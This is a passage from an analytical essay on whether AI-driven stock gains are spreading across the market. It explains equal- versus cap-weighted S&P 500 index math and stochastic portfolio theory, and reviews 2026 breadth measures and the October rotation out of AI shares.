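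Leonid Kogan, Dimitris Papanikolaou and Noah Stoffman proposed a related theory in 2020, in which innovators keep much of the gain from new technology and other households can't buy a share of it in advance. Innovation can therefore raise output and still leave ordinary shareholders worse off. Shares that rise when innovation speeds up protect their owners against this loss, so investors should accept lower average returns on them. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski instead found that companies with high AI betas had higher returns, but a little over two years of rising expectations could produce that result even if the theory is correct.

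There is stronger evidence that existing companies lose when others innovate. In *Measuring Creative Destruction*, Kakhbod, Kogan and colleagues (2026) compared the technology that each US public company described in its annual reports with other companies' recent patents. They counted a company as more exposed if those patents were valuable and close to its own technology. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure was associated with profits about 11% lower after one year and 29% lower after five, relative to similar companies.

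They found no effect on average productivity in the industries concerned, only a wider gap between fast-growing and slow-growing companies. Falling share prices at existing companies are therefore poor evidence that AI is about to raise output. The data end in 2019 and omit innovations by private companies, so they would leave out those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Booms and falls without irrational investors

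Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi offer an explanation of technology booms in which investors are always rational. It starts with the idea that uncertainty about a young company's growth can raise its share price. If the share in the first example is equally likely to grow at 2% or 4%, it is worth $83 at the lower rate and $125 at the higher one. The average is $104, compared with $100 if investors were certain of 3% growth.

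At first, the failure of a new technology would hurt only a few companies. Investors can spread that risk by owning many kinds of shares, so they don't demand a much higher return. If the technology does well, the rest of the economy becomes more likely to adopt it, and its failure would then hurt almost every company. Investors can no longer avoid the risk, so they raise their discount rates. Prices fall in old industries and fall further at the new companies, even while profits improve. For example, suppose a share's annual payments are expected to grow 3% a year. If next year's payment rises from $5 to $5.50 but the discount rate rises from 8% to 9%, the share price falls from $100 to about $92.

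*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited* (Gutierrez and Ready, 2026) argues that this is unlikely to produce a boom and fall. The version of the model that does produce one lets the economy adopt the technology only on one fixed date. If the technology looks almost good enough to adopt as that date approaches, a little good news can change the outcome from no adoption to immediate adoption, and risk jumps.

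When companies can adopt at any time, good news only brings the expected adoption date forward. Gutierrez and Ready show that the share price is then roughly a weighted average, in logarithms, of its value with no adoption and its value with immediate adoption. Suppose those values are $120 and $80, the model has 20 years left, and investors expect adoption in ten. The price is about $98. Bringing adoption forward by a year lowers the price by only 2%, and higher profits can easily outweigh that drop. A jump from no adoption to immediate adoption would lower it by 33%. Under the model's standard settings, when companies can choose when to adopt, prices rise steadily throughout the revolution.

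The historical evidence doesn't support the theory well either. The theory requires share prices to fall while expected profits are still rising, but Gutierrez and Ready find that profitability fell sharply along with prices when the dot-com boom ended. In March 2026 they reported that prices and profitability at AI companies were rising together, at a stage when, according to the theory, prices should already have been falling. The fall in Alphabet's share price in October, despite its fast-growing cloud business, looks closer to the predicted pattern, but the company's overall results had disappointed investors.

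In early 2026, software shares fell while shares of industrial companies and electric utilities rose. This is also evidence against a large increase in economy-wide risk during that period, because higher discount rates should have lowered prices in most industries at once. The difference suggests that investors were changing their minds about which companies would profit from AI.

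## How equal-weighted and cap-weighted indexes differ, and what the gap can show

Investors often judge whether gains have spread beyond the AI builders by comparing two versions of the S&P 500. The standard, cap-weighted index weights each company by its market value, while the equal-weighted index gives every company the same weight. Hargreaves Lansdown's *What equal weighted indices can tell us about markets* (March 2026) treated the equal-weighted index's lead that year as a sign of growing market breadth, meaning that more companies and sectors were contributing to the market's gains. The lead can reflect growing breadth, but it can also appear when only one company's shares rise, or when none do.

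### How S&P builds the two indexes

Both indexes contain the same companies, which a committee at S&P Dow Jones Indices selects. According to the *S&P U.S. Indices Methodology* (2026), a new member must be based in the US and normally needs a market value of at least $22.7 billion. It must also have made a profit in the latest quarter and over the latest four quarters combined. The committee also considers the balance between sectors, so the members aren't simply the 500 largest US companies.

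For the cap-weighted index, S&P multiplies each company's share price by the number of shares available to ordinary investors, which leaves out holdings such as a founder's controlling stake. It then adds up the results:

index level = sum of (share price × available shares) ÷ divisor

The divisor scales a total in the trillions of dollars down to a manageable number. S&P adjusts it whenever a company joins or leaves so that the swap doesn't move the index (S&P Dow Jones Indices, *Index Mathematics Methodology*). If Nvidia's shares rise faster than the rest, its weight in the index, which was about 7% in early 2026, grows automatically.

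S&P gives every company in the equal-weighted index the same weight, which is 0.2% if there are 500 companies. It resets the weights after trading closes on the third Friday of March, June, September and December, but bases them on prices from nine days earlier. The weights are therefore slightly unequal when they take effect, and they drift further apart until the next reset. If a company's shares double early in the quarter and other shares barely move, its weight will be about 0.4% for the rest of the quarter.

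### The gap over one period

An index's return over a short period is the sum of each company's return multiplied by its weight at the start. If w is a company's weight in the cap-weighted index and R is its return, then:

cap-weighted return = sum of w × R

equal-weighted return = sum of (1/N) × R

gap = cap-weighted return − equal-weighted return = sum of (w − 1/N) × R

The average weight is always 1/N, so the term in brackets is a company's distance from the average weight. This makes the gap a multiple of a covariance, which measures whether two quantities tend to be high or low together:

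gap = N × covariance of weights and returns

The gap is positive if companies with larger weights tended to have higher returns, and negative if they tended to have lower ones. It therefore measures whether large companies outperformed small ones, regardless of what the companies do.

The equal-weighted S&P 500 gives each company a weight of 0.2%, so companies that make up less than 0.2% of the cap-weighted index have more influence on the equal-weighted one. The ten largest companies make up about 40% of the cap-weighted index, and the other 490 average about 0.12% each. A 10% rise in Nvidia's shares adds 0.7 percentage points to the cap-weighted index and 0.02 points to the equal-weighted one. A 10% rise in the shares of a company with a cap weight of 0.1% adds twice as much to the equal-weighted index as to the cap-weighted one.

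The gap between the two indexes reveals little about the source of a gain. In an example market of five companies, one is an AI builder that makes up 40% of the cap-weighted index, and the other four make up 15% each. In the equal-weighted index, each company makes up 20%.

| What happens | Cap-weighted return | Equal-weighted return | Gap | Companies that rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four smaller companies gain 10% each | +6% | +8% | −2 points | 4 |
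| The AI builder loses 10% | −4% | −2% | −2 points | 0 |
| One smaller company gains 40% | +6% | +8% | −2 points | 1 |
| The AI builder gains 30% and the others 10% each | +18% | +14% | +4 points | 5 |

The equal-weighted index returns 2 points more than the cap-weighted index whether four companies do well, one does very well or the AI builder does badly. The two returns identify the case where the AI builder does badly, because both indexes fall. They can't distinguish a 10% gain at four companies from a 40% gain at one, since the equal-weighted index returns 8% and the cap-weighted index 6% in both cases.

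The result is also the same whether the company that gains 40% sells oil or memory chips for AI servers. An oil company's gain might have nothing to do with AI, and a memory maker's would come from supplying AI hardware rather than from using AI.

The gap can also make gains look narrower than they are. When the AI builder gains 30%, the cap-weighted index returns 4 percentage points more than the equal-weighted index. Yet the four smaller companies still gain 10% each, as much as they do when the equal-weighted index is ahead.

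The size of the gap also depends on how concentrated the market is. If the AI builder's weight were 60% and the others' 10% each, a 10% gain at the four smaller companies would put the equal-weighted index ahead by 4 points instead of 2. According to Hargreaves Lansdown, the ten largest companies' share of the S&P 500 reached 42% in 2025, the highest in nearly a century. From 2023 to 2025, the cap-weighted index also beat the equal-weighted one by more than in any other three-year period since 1989. Part of that record gap probably reflects the biggest companies' unusually large weights, rather than an unusually large difference between their returns and those of other companies.

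### What rebalancing adds

Over longer periods, the gap also depends on the quarterly resets. To restore equal weights, a fund that tracks the equal-weighted index sells some of the shares that have done best and buys more of those that have done worst. This raises the fund's return if the best performers later lag the rest, and lowers it if they stay ahead.

Suppose a market has two companies, A and B, worth $50 each. B's share price stays the same, while A's share price either doubles and then halves, or doubles twice. An investor puts $100 into a cap-weighted index and $100 into an equal-weighted index, which returns to equal weights after A's first move.

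| | A doubles, then halves | A doubles twice |
|---|---|---|
| Final value, cap-weighted | $100 | $250 |
| Final value, equal-weighted | $112.50 | $225 |
| Equal-weighted log return minus cap-weighted log return | +0.118 | −0.105 |
| Part from the change in diversity | 0 | −0.223 |
| Part from excess growth | +0.118 | +0.118 |

When A doubles and then halves, the equal-weighted investor gains 12.5% although both companies end up worth exactly what they were at the start. The last three rows of the table explain the difference using a method that the mathematician Robert Fernholz developed in the 1990s. It uses logarithmic returns, which add up neatly over time:

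log return of the equal-weighted index − log return of the cap-weighted index = change in diversity + excess growth

Diversity describes how evenly market value is spread among companies. In this formula, it is the average natural logarithm of the companies' weights in the cap-weighted index. It is highest when all weights are equal and falls as the market becomes more concentrated. When A doubles twice, its share of the market rises from 50% to 80%, and diversity falls by 0.223.

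Excess growth is the difference between the equal-weighted index's log return and the average log return of its members. When prices change in many small steps, it builds up at this rate:

excess growth rate = ½ × (average variance of the shares − variance of the equal-weighted index)

Variance measures how much returns fluctuate. The excess growth rate is highest when individual shares are volatile but don't move together, because their ups and downs then partly cancel out in the index. *Stochastic Portfolio Theory* (Fernholz and Karatzas, 2008) shows that this rate can't be negative for a portfolio that never bets against shares. The equal-weighted index should therefore outperform the cap-weighted one over any period in which diversity doesn't fall. It underperforms when the market becomes concentrated quickly enough to outweigh excess growth, as when A doubles twice.

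*Active Portfolio Management in Concentrated Equity Markets* (Ceco, Shi and Wong, 2026) puts the historical average of diversity in the S&P 500 at about −6.95, which corresponds to a typical weight of about 0.1%, half what each company would have under equal weighting. In the paper's data, which end in 2024, diversity had fallen to a level last seen in the dot-com bubble. *A mathematical study of the excess growth rate* (2025) attributes the low diversity of the US market to the emergence of large technology companies.

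### Where the theory and the real index differ

Fernholz's formula is exact if the list of companies never changes, share prices move without sudden jumps, and investors rebalance continuously at no cost. The simple version also leaves out dividends. The formula does not require investors to be rational or small companies to grow faster than large ones. Like the Kalecki-Levy identity for profits, it divides a total into parts without showing what caused them. A fall in diversity, for example, might come from AI, a banking merger or a slump among small retailers.

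The assumption that the list of companies is fixed causes the most trouble. When a larger company replaces a shrinking one in the index, measured diversity rises, but investors who track the equal-weighted index earn nothing from the swap. Fernholz's theory corrects for this with a term called leakage. Taljaard and Maré (2021) explain in *Why has the equal weight portfolio underperformed* that leakage mostly hurts the equal-weighted index, which holds much more of the smallest companies. *Traveling Waves in Equity Markets with Rank-Based Entry and Exit* (2026) states that leakage is proportional to the weight a portfolio gives to companies on the edge of index membership.

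Leakage can eliminate most of the benefit. Using monthly S&P 500 data from 1977 to 1994, Ceco and colleagues estimated that the equal-weighted portfolio gained only about a quarter as much from volatility as the simple formula predicts. An analyst who relied on that formula would expect the equal-weighted index to do much better than it does, and might mistake the shortfall for a sign that large companies were pulling ahead.

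Campbell, Song and Wong (2024), in *Macroscopic properties of equity markets*, studied US shares from 1962 to 2024 and found that a fixed group of companies tends to become more concentrated over time, while companies joining and leaving keep the market as a whole more diverse. Growing concentration within a fixed group is therefore normal and need not be caused by AI.

### The equal-weighted index's long-run lead

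The equal-weighted index has usually beaten the cap-weighted one over long periods, but the margin has varied widely. The table gives total returns from Taljaard and Maré, who rebalanced the equal-weighted portfolio monthly and left out trading costs.

| Period | Equal-weighted S&P 500 | Cap-weighted S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | +53.4% | −10.0% |
| 2005–2010 | +13.6% | +3.4% |
| 2010–2015 | +125.3% | +104.9% |
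| 2015–2020 | +60.7% | +74.5% |

The equal-weighted portfolio's largest lead over the cap-weighted one and its only shortfall both came before ChatGPT's release. It did best after the dot-com bubble, when the largest technology companies fell from very high valuations, and it lagged in the late 2010s as the index became more concentrated.

Researchers disagree about why equal weighting has earned higher returns than cap weighting. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *FAQ* attributes more than half of the equal-weighted index's extra return to its larger holdings of smaller companies. It also credits a tilt toward cheaply valued shares and away from recent winners. Banner, Fernholz and colleagues (2018), in *Diversification, Volatility, and Surprising Alpha*, argue that excess growth is the main reason. Among the 1,000 largest US companies from 1964 to 2012, they found that an equal-weighted portfolio's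 log return was 1.86 percentage points a year higher than a cap-weighted one's. Its excess growth was 1.95 points higher, while the average growth of the individual shares was only 0.07 points higher. These two figures don't add up to exactly 1.86 because each is a separate estimate.

The two explanations overlap, because smaller companies' shares are more volatile and holding more of them raises excess growth. Still, Banner and colleagues found that an equal-weighted portfolio can outperform a cap-weighted one for decades even if smaller companies' shares grow no faster than large ones', so the gap may not reflect business success.

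Based on past returns, we would therefore expect the equal-weighted index to lead slightly even if AI had no effect, but it is unclear by how much. In Taljaard and Maré's data, the lead was 1.4 points a year from 1996 to early 2020. Ceco and colleagues' figures for 1995 to 2024, which include trading costs, imply a lead of only about half a point a year.

### What the gap can and cannot show

The gap is a good measure of how much the index's return depended on its largest members. If the cap-weighted index gains 20% and the equal-weighted one 8%, an investor who held equal amounts of every company missed more than half of the gain. The equal-weighted return is also close to the average return of a large listed company, but that average may not be typical. In the five-company market, a single 40% gain produces an average gain of 8% while the median company gains nothing.

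Investors who treat size as a stand-in for AI can misread the gap. Large companies include banks, retailers and drug makers, while many small members of the S&P 500 sell equipment or services to data centers. Both indexes hold the same AI builders and suppliers in different proportions. A rise in a supplier's shares lifts the equal-weighted index more if the supplier's weight in the cap-weighted index is below 0.2%, and less if it is above. A boom in AI orders can therefore push the gap either way. Micron earned almost 5% of the S&P 500's profits in the third quarter of 2026, so its weight is presumably far above 0.2%, and a rise in its shares would make the market look narrower. An electrical contractor's shares could rise because of the same data centers and make the market look broader.

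Differences in sector weights can create a gap even if company size has no effect on returns. According to Hargreaves Lansdown, the information technology and communication sectors make up about 44% of the cap-weighted index but only 17% of the equal-weighted index. If every company in those two sectors gained 20% and every other company gained 5%, the cap-weighted index would gain 11.6% and the equal-weighted index about 7.6%, a 4-point gap due entirely to sector weights. The equal-weighted index also has more exposure to energy and industrial companies, so a rise in oil prices can easily look like AI's gains spreading to more companies.

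The gap also doesn't show whether shares rose or fell. In 2022 the equal-weighted index beat the cap-weighted one by about 7 percentage points, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices, but both lost money. The equal-weighted index was ahead because the average company lost less than the largest ones.

### Comparing companies within sectors

One repair is to compare large and small companies separately in each sector, then combine the results using the same sector weights for both. S&P publishes equal-weighted versions of its sector indexes, which make this possible:

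sector-neutral gap = sum of sector weight × (cap-weighted sector return − equal-weighted sector return)

The sector-neutral gap removes the effect of the equal-weighted index's smaller technology holdings. In the example where two sectors gain 20% and the rest gain 5%, this gap is zero because large and small companies do equally well within each sector.

The remaining gap still measures differences by company size. In technology, it mostly compares the largest AI companies with smaller ones. Indexology Blog's *Weighting in the Wings* (2025) notes that the equal-weighted technology index also tilts toward cheaper shares and away from recent winners. In industrials, the sector-neutral gap compares large and small companies without separating data center suppliers from other companies.

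An index can also give every industry the same weight while weighting the companies within each industry by market value. Barnes and Raghavan did this for the Russell 1000, an index of about 1,000 large US companies, from January 2023 to January 2026. The cap-weighted Russell 1000 did much better than the industry-equal version, which performed about as well as the Russell 2000, an index of smaller companies. Much of the large companies' apparent advantage therefore came from the weight and performance of big technology companies.

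This comparison shows whether gains were spread across industries, but not whether they came from using AI. Industrial companies and electric utilities that supply the buildout would raise an industry-equal index even if no company outside technology had found a profitable use for AI.

### Leaving out AI companies

An index that excludes AI builders and suppliers is a more direct measure, because it tracks only the other firms. S&P's ready-made versions are too crude for this because they exclude whole sectors. The S&P 500 without information technology would still include Alphabet and Meta, which S&P classifies as communication companies, and Amazon and Tesla, which it classifies as sellers of consumer goods. It would also exclude technology companies that mainly use AI.

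A researcher can instead exclude builders and suppliers by name. The next table applies this to the five-company market, assuming that the memory maker is the only supplier, which leaves three companies.

| What happens | Gap between the two indexes | Average return without AI builders and suppliers | Median return without AI builders and suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four smaller companies gain 10% each | −2 points | +10% | +10% |
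| The AI builder loses 10% | −2 points | 0% | 0% |
| A memory maker gains 40% | −2 points | 0% | 0% |
| An oil company gains 40% | −2 points | +13.3% | 0% |

The gap between equal-weighted and cap-weighted returns is the same in all four cases. Excluding the AI companies distinguishes a broad gain from a loss at an AI builder or a boom at a supplier, and using the median also keeps one oil company's gain from being mistaken for a broad one. Together, these two measures show how widely gains are spread much better than the gap does.

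The researcher has to fix the list of AI companies before the period begins. If companies are added because their shares rose on AI news, the remaining companies will look worse almost by definition. The researcher should ideally report the result both with and without companies that make only part of their sales to data centers.

Even a perfect list can't show whether the remaining companies gained from AI or from something else, such as lower interest rates.

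### Comparing companies by their exposure to AI

A regression can use differences between companies to look for gains from AI use. It estimates how returns vary with several characteristics at once:

return = constant + b × AI use + c × AI supply + d × log of market value + sector effects + unexplained part

AI use could be scored from what a company did with AI before the period began, and AI supply could be measured as the share of its sales that went to data centers. The estimate of b is then the extra return at companies that used AI more, compared with companies of similar size in the same sector that made the same share of their sales to data centers. This is the only one of the three repairs meant to separate gains from using AI from gains from supplying it.

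Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski's AI betas wouldn't measure AI use well, because they don't separate users from suppliers. Filings and surveys measure use more directly. Measuring supply would take a lot of guesswork, because few companies report what share of their sales goes to data centers.

There are also few serious users of AI outside the technology sector, only about 35 by Yu and colleagues' count. If yearly returns at such companies typically vary by 30 percentage points around their average, the average for 35 of them has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. A 4% rise in their share prices from AI would be too small to distinguish from chance variation. Pooling several years or including companies outside the S&P 500 would help, but smaller companies usually disclose less about how they use AI.

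Like an event study, a regression can't detect a gain that every company shares equally. If companies that use AI heavily were already better managed, the coefficient b would include the value of good management. Comparing each company's returns before and after it adopted AI would reduce that problem, although investors may have raised the share price before it adopted AI, as soon as they expected it to.

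## What market breadth measures recorded in 2026

In late August 2026, the equal-weighted S&P 500 was well ahead of the cap-weighted index for the year. It had fallen behind by the start of October but was ahead again by the end of that month. Many investors took the October reversal as a sign that money was moving from AI shares into the rest of the market. Other measures of breadth can help check whether they were right.

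### Counting companies instead of weighting them

The simplest measure compares how many shares rose with how many fell:

net advances = number of shares that rose − number that fell

In December 2025, 242 shares in the S&P 500 rose and 260 fell, according to S&P Global, so net advances were −18, down from +147 in November. Analysts usually calculate net advances every day and add up the results to draw an advance-decline line. The line falls when most shares are falling, even if a few large companies are lifting the index. Its weakness is that a gain of 0.1% counts as much as a gain of 10%.

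Another measure is the percentage of companies whose shares trade above their moving average, the average closing price over the last 50 or 200 trading days. It shows how many shares have been rising lately, but it reacts slowly. A share that dropped 30% in the summer and has since gained 10% is probably still below its 200-day average.

Analysts also look at how far each share has dropped from its highest price:

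fall from peak = 1 − (current price ÷ highest past price)

The median of these figures describes the typical company. It can be large even in a month when most shares rise, because a company whose shares peaked two years ago is still below that peak.

Concentration measures describe how market value is distributed, whichever way prices are moving. One is the combined weight of the ten largest companies. Another uses every company's weight, w, in the cap-weighted index:

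effective number of companies = 1 ÷ sum of w²

If 500 companies all have the same weight, the effective number is 500. In the earlier five-company market, where one company makes up 40% and the others 15% each, it is 1 ÷ (0.40² + 4 × 0.15²), or 4. The ten largest members of the S&P 500 make up about 40% of its value, so its effective number is at most about 60.

Average correlation measures how closely shares move together, averaged across every pair of companies. A figure near 1 means that shares rise and fall together, and a figure near 0 means that their movements are mostly unrelated. Dispersion measures how widely companies' returns differ from the index's return. Neither shows which companies are doing well. Correlation can be low because AI shares are rising while others fall, or the other way round.

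### January to August

By February 6, 2026, an index of the ten largest companies was 5% behind the S&P 500 for the year, as investors worried about the cost of AI, according to *Tech Tantrums* (Ganti, 2026). *Consider This Alternative Way To Invest in the S&P 500* (Advisorpedia, 2026) cites the Financial Times as reporting that the equal-weighted index had one of its best starts in decades relative to the cap-weighted one.

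Part of that lead came from losses at large companies. The S&P 500 fell 0.9% in February, while the Russell 2000, an index of smaller companies, rose 0.7%, according to S&P Global's *S&P 500 dips 0.9% in February* (2026). Shares of insurers and software companies fell sharply.

In March the war with Iran and rising oil prices affected almost every company at once. Correlations rose and dispersion fell to 25% by March 18, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Return of the Macro* (2026). Differences between companies widened again over the summer. The S&P 500 fell 1.1% in June and 0.1% in July (Lazzaro and Jain, *S&P 500 dips 0.1% in July amid inflation, earnings crosswinds*, 2026), but more shares were rising. S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) describes July as one of the year's clearest rotations, with investors moving into cheaply valued, dividend-paying and defensive shares. An index of how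 much options traders expected companies' returns to differ reached a record 47.51 that month.

By August 26, a fund tracking the equal-weighted index had gained 15.95% for the year, compared with 12.37% for one tracking the cap-weighted index (Fortune, 2026). AI suppliers had also done very well, so the equal-weighted lead did not depend on a slump in AI shares over the year as a whole. An index of the S&P 500's recent winners, many of them chipmakers, had gained 20.2% by mid-August (S&P Dow Jones Indices, *Mondo Mashups*, 2026).

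### September

Breadth then narrowed quickly. Technology was the only S&P 500 sector to rise in September, according to MarketWatch's *The stock market is anything but normal right now* (2026). The index fell only slightly, but the equal-weighted fund was heading for its seventh weekly loss in a row. On the New York Stock Exchange, more shares had hit one-year lows than highs on 23 straight trading days.

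| Measure, late September to early October | Reading |
|---|---|
| S&P 500's distance from its record high | 2% |
| Median company's fall from its own peak | 17% |
| Companies below their 50-day average | About 80% |
| Companies below their 200-day average | About 60% |
| Ten largest companies' share of market value | About 40% |
| Average correlation between shares | 0.06 |

Goldman called this the narrowest breadth since the dot-com bubble, according to 李, and the correlation was the lowest in the bank's ten years of data. Michael Hartnett of Bank of America calculated that the "AI Big 10" had reached 42% of market value, slightly more than leading technology stocks held at the peak of the dot-com boom.

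Rising interest rates are a good explanation for much of the narrowing. Jonathan Krinsky of the brokerage BTIG pointed out that the technology-heavy Nasdaq-100 had pulled ahead of the Russell 2000 in step with long-term bond rates. In mid-August, smaller companies' shares were 10 percentage points ahead of large companies' for the year. They lost that lead within eight weeks, and the investment strategist Charlie Bilello blamed higher borrowing costs, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Small caps lost a 10-point lead to large caps* (2026). If AI borrowing helped raise interest rates, it may have hurt other companies' shares, but that link is as disputed here as it is for housing.

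### The October reversal

In October, the equal-weighted S&P 500 rose 4.8% and beat the cap-weighted index by 5.7 percentage points. 24/7 Wall St.'s *S&P 500 Equal-Weight's Biggest Monthly Edge Over Cap-Weight Since 2009* (2026) takes these figures from the Kobeissi Letter, a market commentary account on X.

Other reports support the size of the lead. Institutional Investor's *Even Market-Neutral Funds Couldn’t Escape the AI Slump in October* reports that the cap-weighted index lost 0.87% that month. That return is 5.7 points below a 4.8% gain. EconoTimes' *CNA Says S&P 500 Information Technology Sector Fell 6.8% in October* (2026) cites figures from the trading firm IG that show the equal-weighted index up 4.4% and the cap-weighted index down 1.1% over the four weeks to October 30. The article, which relays reporting by the broadcaster CNA, also says that nine of the 11 sectors and more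 than 70% of companies gained.

The lead's historical rank is less certain. The Kobeissi Letter ranks it as the widest since April 2009 and the second widest since the 1990s. Edaily's *AI 빼고 다 잘나간다?”…美증시서 벌어진 역대급 반전* (2026), which relays a MarketWatch report from October 27, also describes a record reversal from the month before.

The lead looks less remarkable given the equal-weighted index's decline in September. The index was about 6% below its record on October 1, so its 4.8% gain in October still left it slightly short of that record. Rough year-to-date figures can be calculated from these numbers, Fortune's August figures and the year-end index level in EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Closes Oct. 12 Lower, 2026 Price Return Reaches 14.05%* (2026). At the start of October, the equal-weighted index was up about 9% for the year and the cap-weighted index about 12%. By the end of the month, they were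 up about 14% and 11%, which roughly restored the position of late August.

*Beneath the Index*, from the weekly newsletter Der Stieg (2026), breaks the index's moves down by sector. The table shows some of the main moves.

| Week ending | S&P 500 | Notable sector moves |
|---|---|---|
| October 2 | −0.27% | Technology +1.34% |
| October 9 | +1.15% | Consumer cyclical +3.16% |
| October 16 | −1.95% | Healthcare +3.37% |
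| October 23 | −0.47% | Healthcare +1.47%, communication services −6.27% |
| October 30 | −0.57% | Healthcare +3.16%, industrials +2.04% |
| November 6 | −2.68% | Consumer cyclical +2.81%, communication services +2.31% |

Even a sector's gain can come mostly from one company. Der Stieg called the week ending October 9 a broad rally, but Amazon's contribution equaled more than half the net gain of the leading sector, consumer cyclical companies.

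### How much of the lead came from AI shares

According to the Kobeissi Letter, AI shares fell more than 13% in October, while the rest of the S&P 500 gained 8%. These two figures can be checked against the index returns. If AI companies make up a share w of the cap-weighted index, then:

−13% × w + 8% × (1 − w) = −0.87%

The weight works out to about 42%, the same as Hartnett's figure for the AI Big 10, so the numbers are at least plausible.

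How the lead splits depends on how many companies are on the AI list. If large and small companies within each group had the same average return, AI companies would have to make up 15% of the equal-weighted index, or about 76 companies, for the index to gain 4.8%. If the list instead contains only the AI Big 10, they make up 2% of the equal-weighted index. The average company outside AI must then have gained about 5%, because a gain of 8% would have lifted the index by more than 7%.

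| | 76 AI companies | 10 AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain at the other companies, equally weighted | 8% | About 5% |
| Part of the lead from falling AI shares | 3.5 points | 5.2 points |
| Part of the lead from the other companies | 2.2 points | 0.4 points |
| AI losses' share of the lead | About 60% | About 90% |

In either case, most of the lead came from share-price losses at AI companies. The other companies' gains explain why the equal-weighted index rose at all, but they lifted both indexes. The calculation treats an unchanged share price as the neutral result. If every share would have gained 1% without any news, AI companies' losses would account for slightly more of the lead.

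The shorter list may be more accurate. The cap-weighted S&P 500 without AI reached a record on October 30, while the equal-weighted index seems to have finished the month just below its own record. This suggests that larger companies outside AI did better than smaller ones. Eli Lilly, one of the largest drug makers, gained 11.31% in the last week, according to Der Stieg.

AI's role looks smaller when measured by official sectors. Information technology made up 38.4% of the S&P 500 in late October and fell 6.8% that month, which took about 2.6 percentage points off the index. Given the index's overall return, the other ten sectors together must have gained about 2.8%. The technology sector's smaller weight in the equal-weighted index explains only 2 to 2.5 points of that index's 5.7-point lead. Much of the rest comes from differences within sectors and from AI builders in other sectors, such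 as Alphabet and Amazon. The technology sector's 6.8% fall is compatible with a 13% fall in AI shares if other technology companies gained. Apple, for example, rose 2.03% in the week to October 16, the S&P 500's worst week of the month.

### Interest rates, oil and profits

Lower interest rates might have helped the companies that suffered in September, but they can't explain much of a 4.8% monthly gain. The research firm Bespoke noticed in mid-October that the equal-weighted fund had risen and chip shares had fallen during a minor drop in rates, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Equal weight rallies as semis pull back* (2026). That drop lasted only a week or so, and mortgage rates rose over September and October as a whole.

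Oil explains even less of the equal-weighted index's lead. Exxon Mobil's shares rose 5.94% in the week to October 16, as oil prices climbed. If energy companies were 3% of the cap-weighted index and 4% of the equal-weighted one, a 10% rise in their shares would widen the lead by only 0.1 percentage points. Higher oil prices also raise costs for airlines, factories and most other businesses. *The Topping AI Trade* (Duru, 2026) noted strong breadth at the end of October despite rising oil prices.

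A move between sectors fits the weekly figures better. Healthcare shares gained about 8% over the three weeks to October 30, while the S&P 500 fell about 3%. Investors often buy healthcare shares when they are nervous, because people need medicine even in a downturn. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski found that these shares also tended to do worse when AI use grew quickly. Their rise in October may therefore reflect lower hopes for AI, and it is not evidence that hospitals and drug makers were profiting from AI.

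Better profits are another likely cause. FactSet's estimate of third-quarter profit growth at the other 493 companies rose by about 6 percentage points between mid-October and early November. Micron had reported in September, so it can't explain the increase. So investors were learning that many other companies had beaten expectations in the same weeks that those companies' shares were rising. Those profits may not have come from using AI, though.

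### November and early December

Technology shares kept falling after the election. The S&P 500 lost 203 points in the week to November 6, according to Der Stieg, although its three strongest sectors added 44 points, so the remaining sectors must have subtracted 247. If all of that came from technology, the sector fell more than 8% in a week. By November 6, the index was 5.6% below its close on October 9.

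Thackray (2026), in *Equal weight S&P 500 ETFs playing defence*, was still presenting equal-weighted funds as a defensive holding on November 26. A nervous investor may buy such a fund to own less Nvidia, without expecting AI's gains to spread to firms such as grocery chains.

By December 1, meanwhile, third-quarter profit growth had turned out to be broader than analysts had expected.

### Where prices and profits disagreed

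Share prices and profits indicated similar breadth for part of the year. Goldman expected profit growth to be more concentrated in the third quarter than in the first two, and price breadth was much narrower in September than in July.

Among individual sectors, analysts expected third-quarter profits to grow fastest in energy and technology. Yet in September shares fell in every sector except technology, including energy, and in October technology shares had their worst month since March 2025. Investors had probably priced in much of the technology growth already. Micron's shares had risen more than 231% in 2026 by early October, and 李 reports that they didn't jump when the company beat forecasts, because investors were now asking how long its growth could last.

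The typical company's shares, by contrast, were 17% below their peak in September, while its profit was growing by about 9%, or perhaps 13% once results came in. Suppose a company's share price peaked a year ago at $100, when it earned $5 a share. If the price is now $83 and it earns $5.45 a share, investors have cut what they pay for each dollar of profit from $20 to about $15. Higher interest rates or fear of new AI competitors could cause such a cut.

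According to Goldman, the ten largest companies in the S&P 500 made up about 40% of the index's value and 37% of its expected profits. Investors were paying only slightly more per dollar of expected profit at these companies than at the others in the index, so the high concentration alone is not strong evidence of a bubble. However, both percentages would be too high if AI profits fell short of expectations.

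### Does narrow breadth predict later returns?

According to MarketWatch, September's figures led some investors to expect lagging shares to rally and others to expect the AI leaders to fall. Krinsky thought the gap between the two indexes would narrow either way, more likely through a fall in the S&P 500. The gap narrowed in October, when the S&P 500 fell slightly but most of its stocks rose.

Earlier readings this low aren't good guides to what happens after a narrow rally. This many companies were last below their 200-day average in April 2025, after new tariffs had shaken the market. The S&P 500 recovered and finished 2025 up 16.39%. The last comparable run of new lows was in October 2023, near the end of another sell-off. In both cases the index had already fallen a long way, so low breadth mostly reflected cheap shares, whereas in September 2026 the index was almost at a record.

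A prediction about relative returns has more support. S&P Dow Jones Indices observes that the equal-weighted index has tended to outperform after periods of extreme concentration. The best-known example is its large lead after the dot-com bubble.

However, Hartnett compares the AI Big 10 with only five episodes in almost 150 years: American railroads in 1881, the 1920s, the "Nifty Fifty" of popular large companies, Japan's bubble and the dot-com boom. The size of the effect is therefore very uncertain. Over the four five-year periods in Taljaard and Maré's data, the equal-weighted index's lead ranged from −14 to +63 percentage points. With results that variable, an average over five episodes would have a margin of error of nearly 30 points either way.

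Concentration can keep rising for years, which also makes it hard to time a switch to equal weighting. An investor who switched in early 2023 because the market already looked concentrated would have missed the cap-weighted index's unusually large lead over the next three years. The equal-weighted index's lead in October 2026 would have made up only a small part of that lead.

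## Gains and losses that share indexes leave out

Even a perfect measure of the S&P 500's breadth would miss most of the American economy. Most private-sector workers work for employers that no share index includes, and more than four in ten families own no shares.

### Companies outside the index

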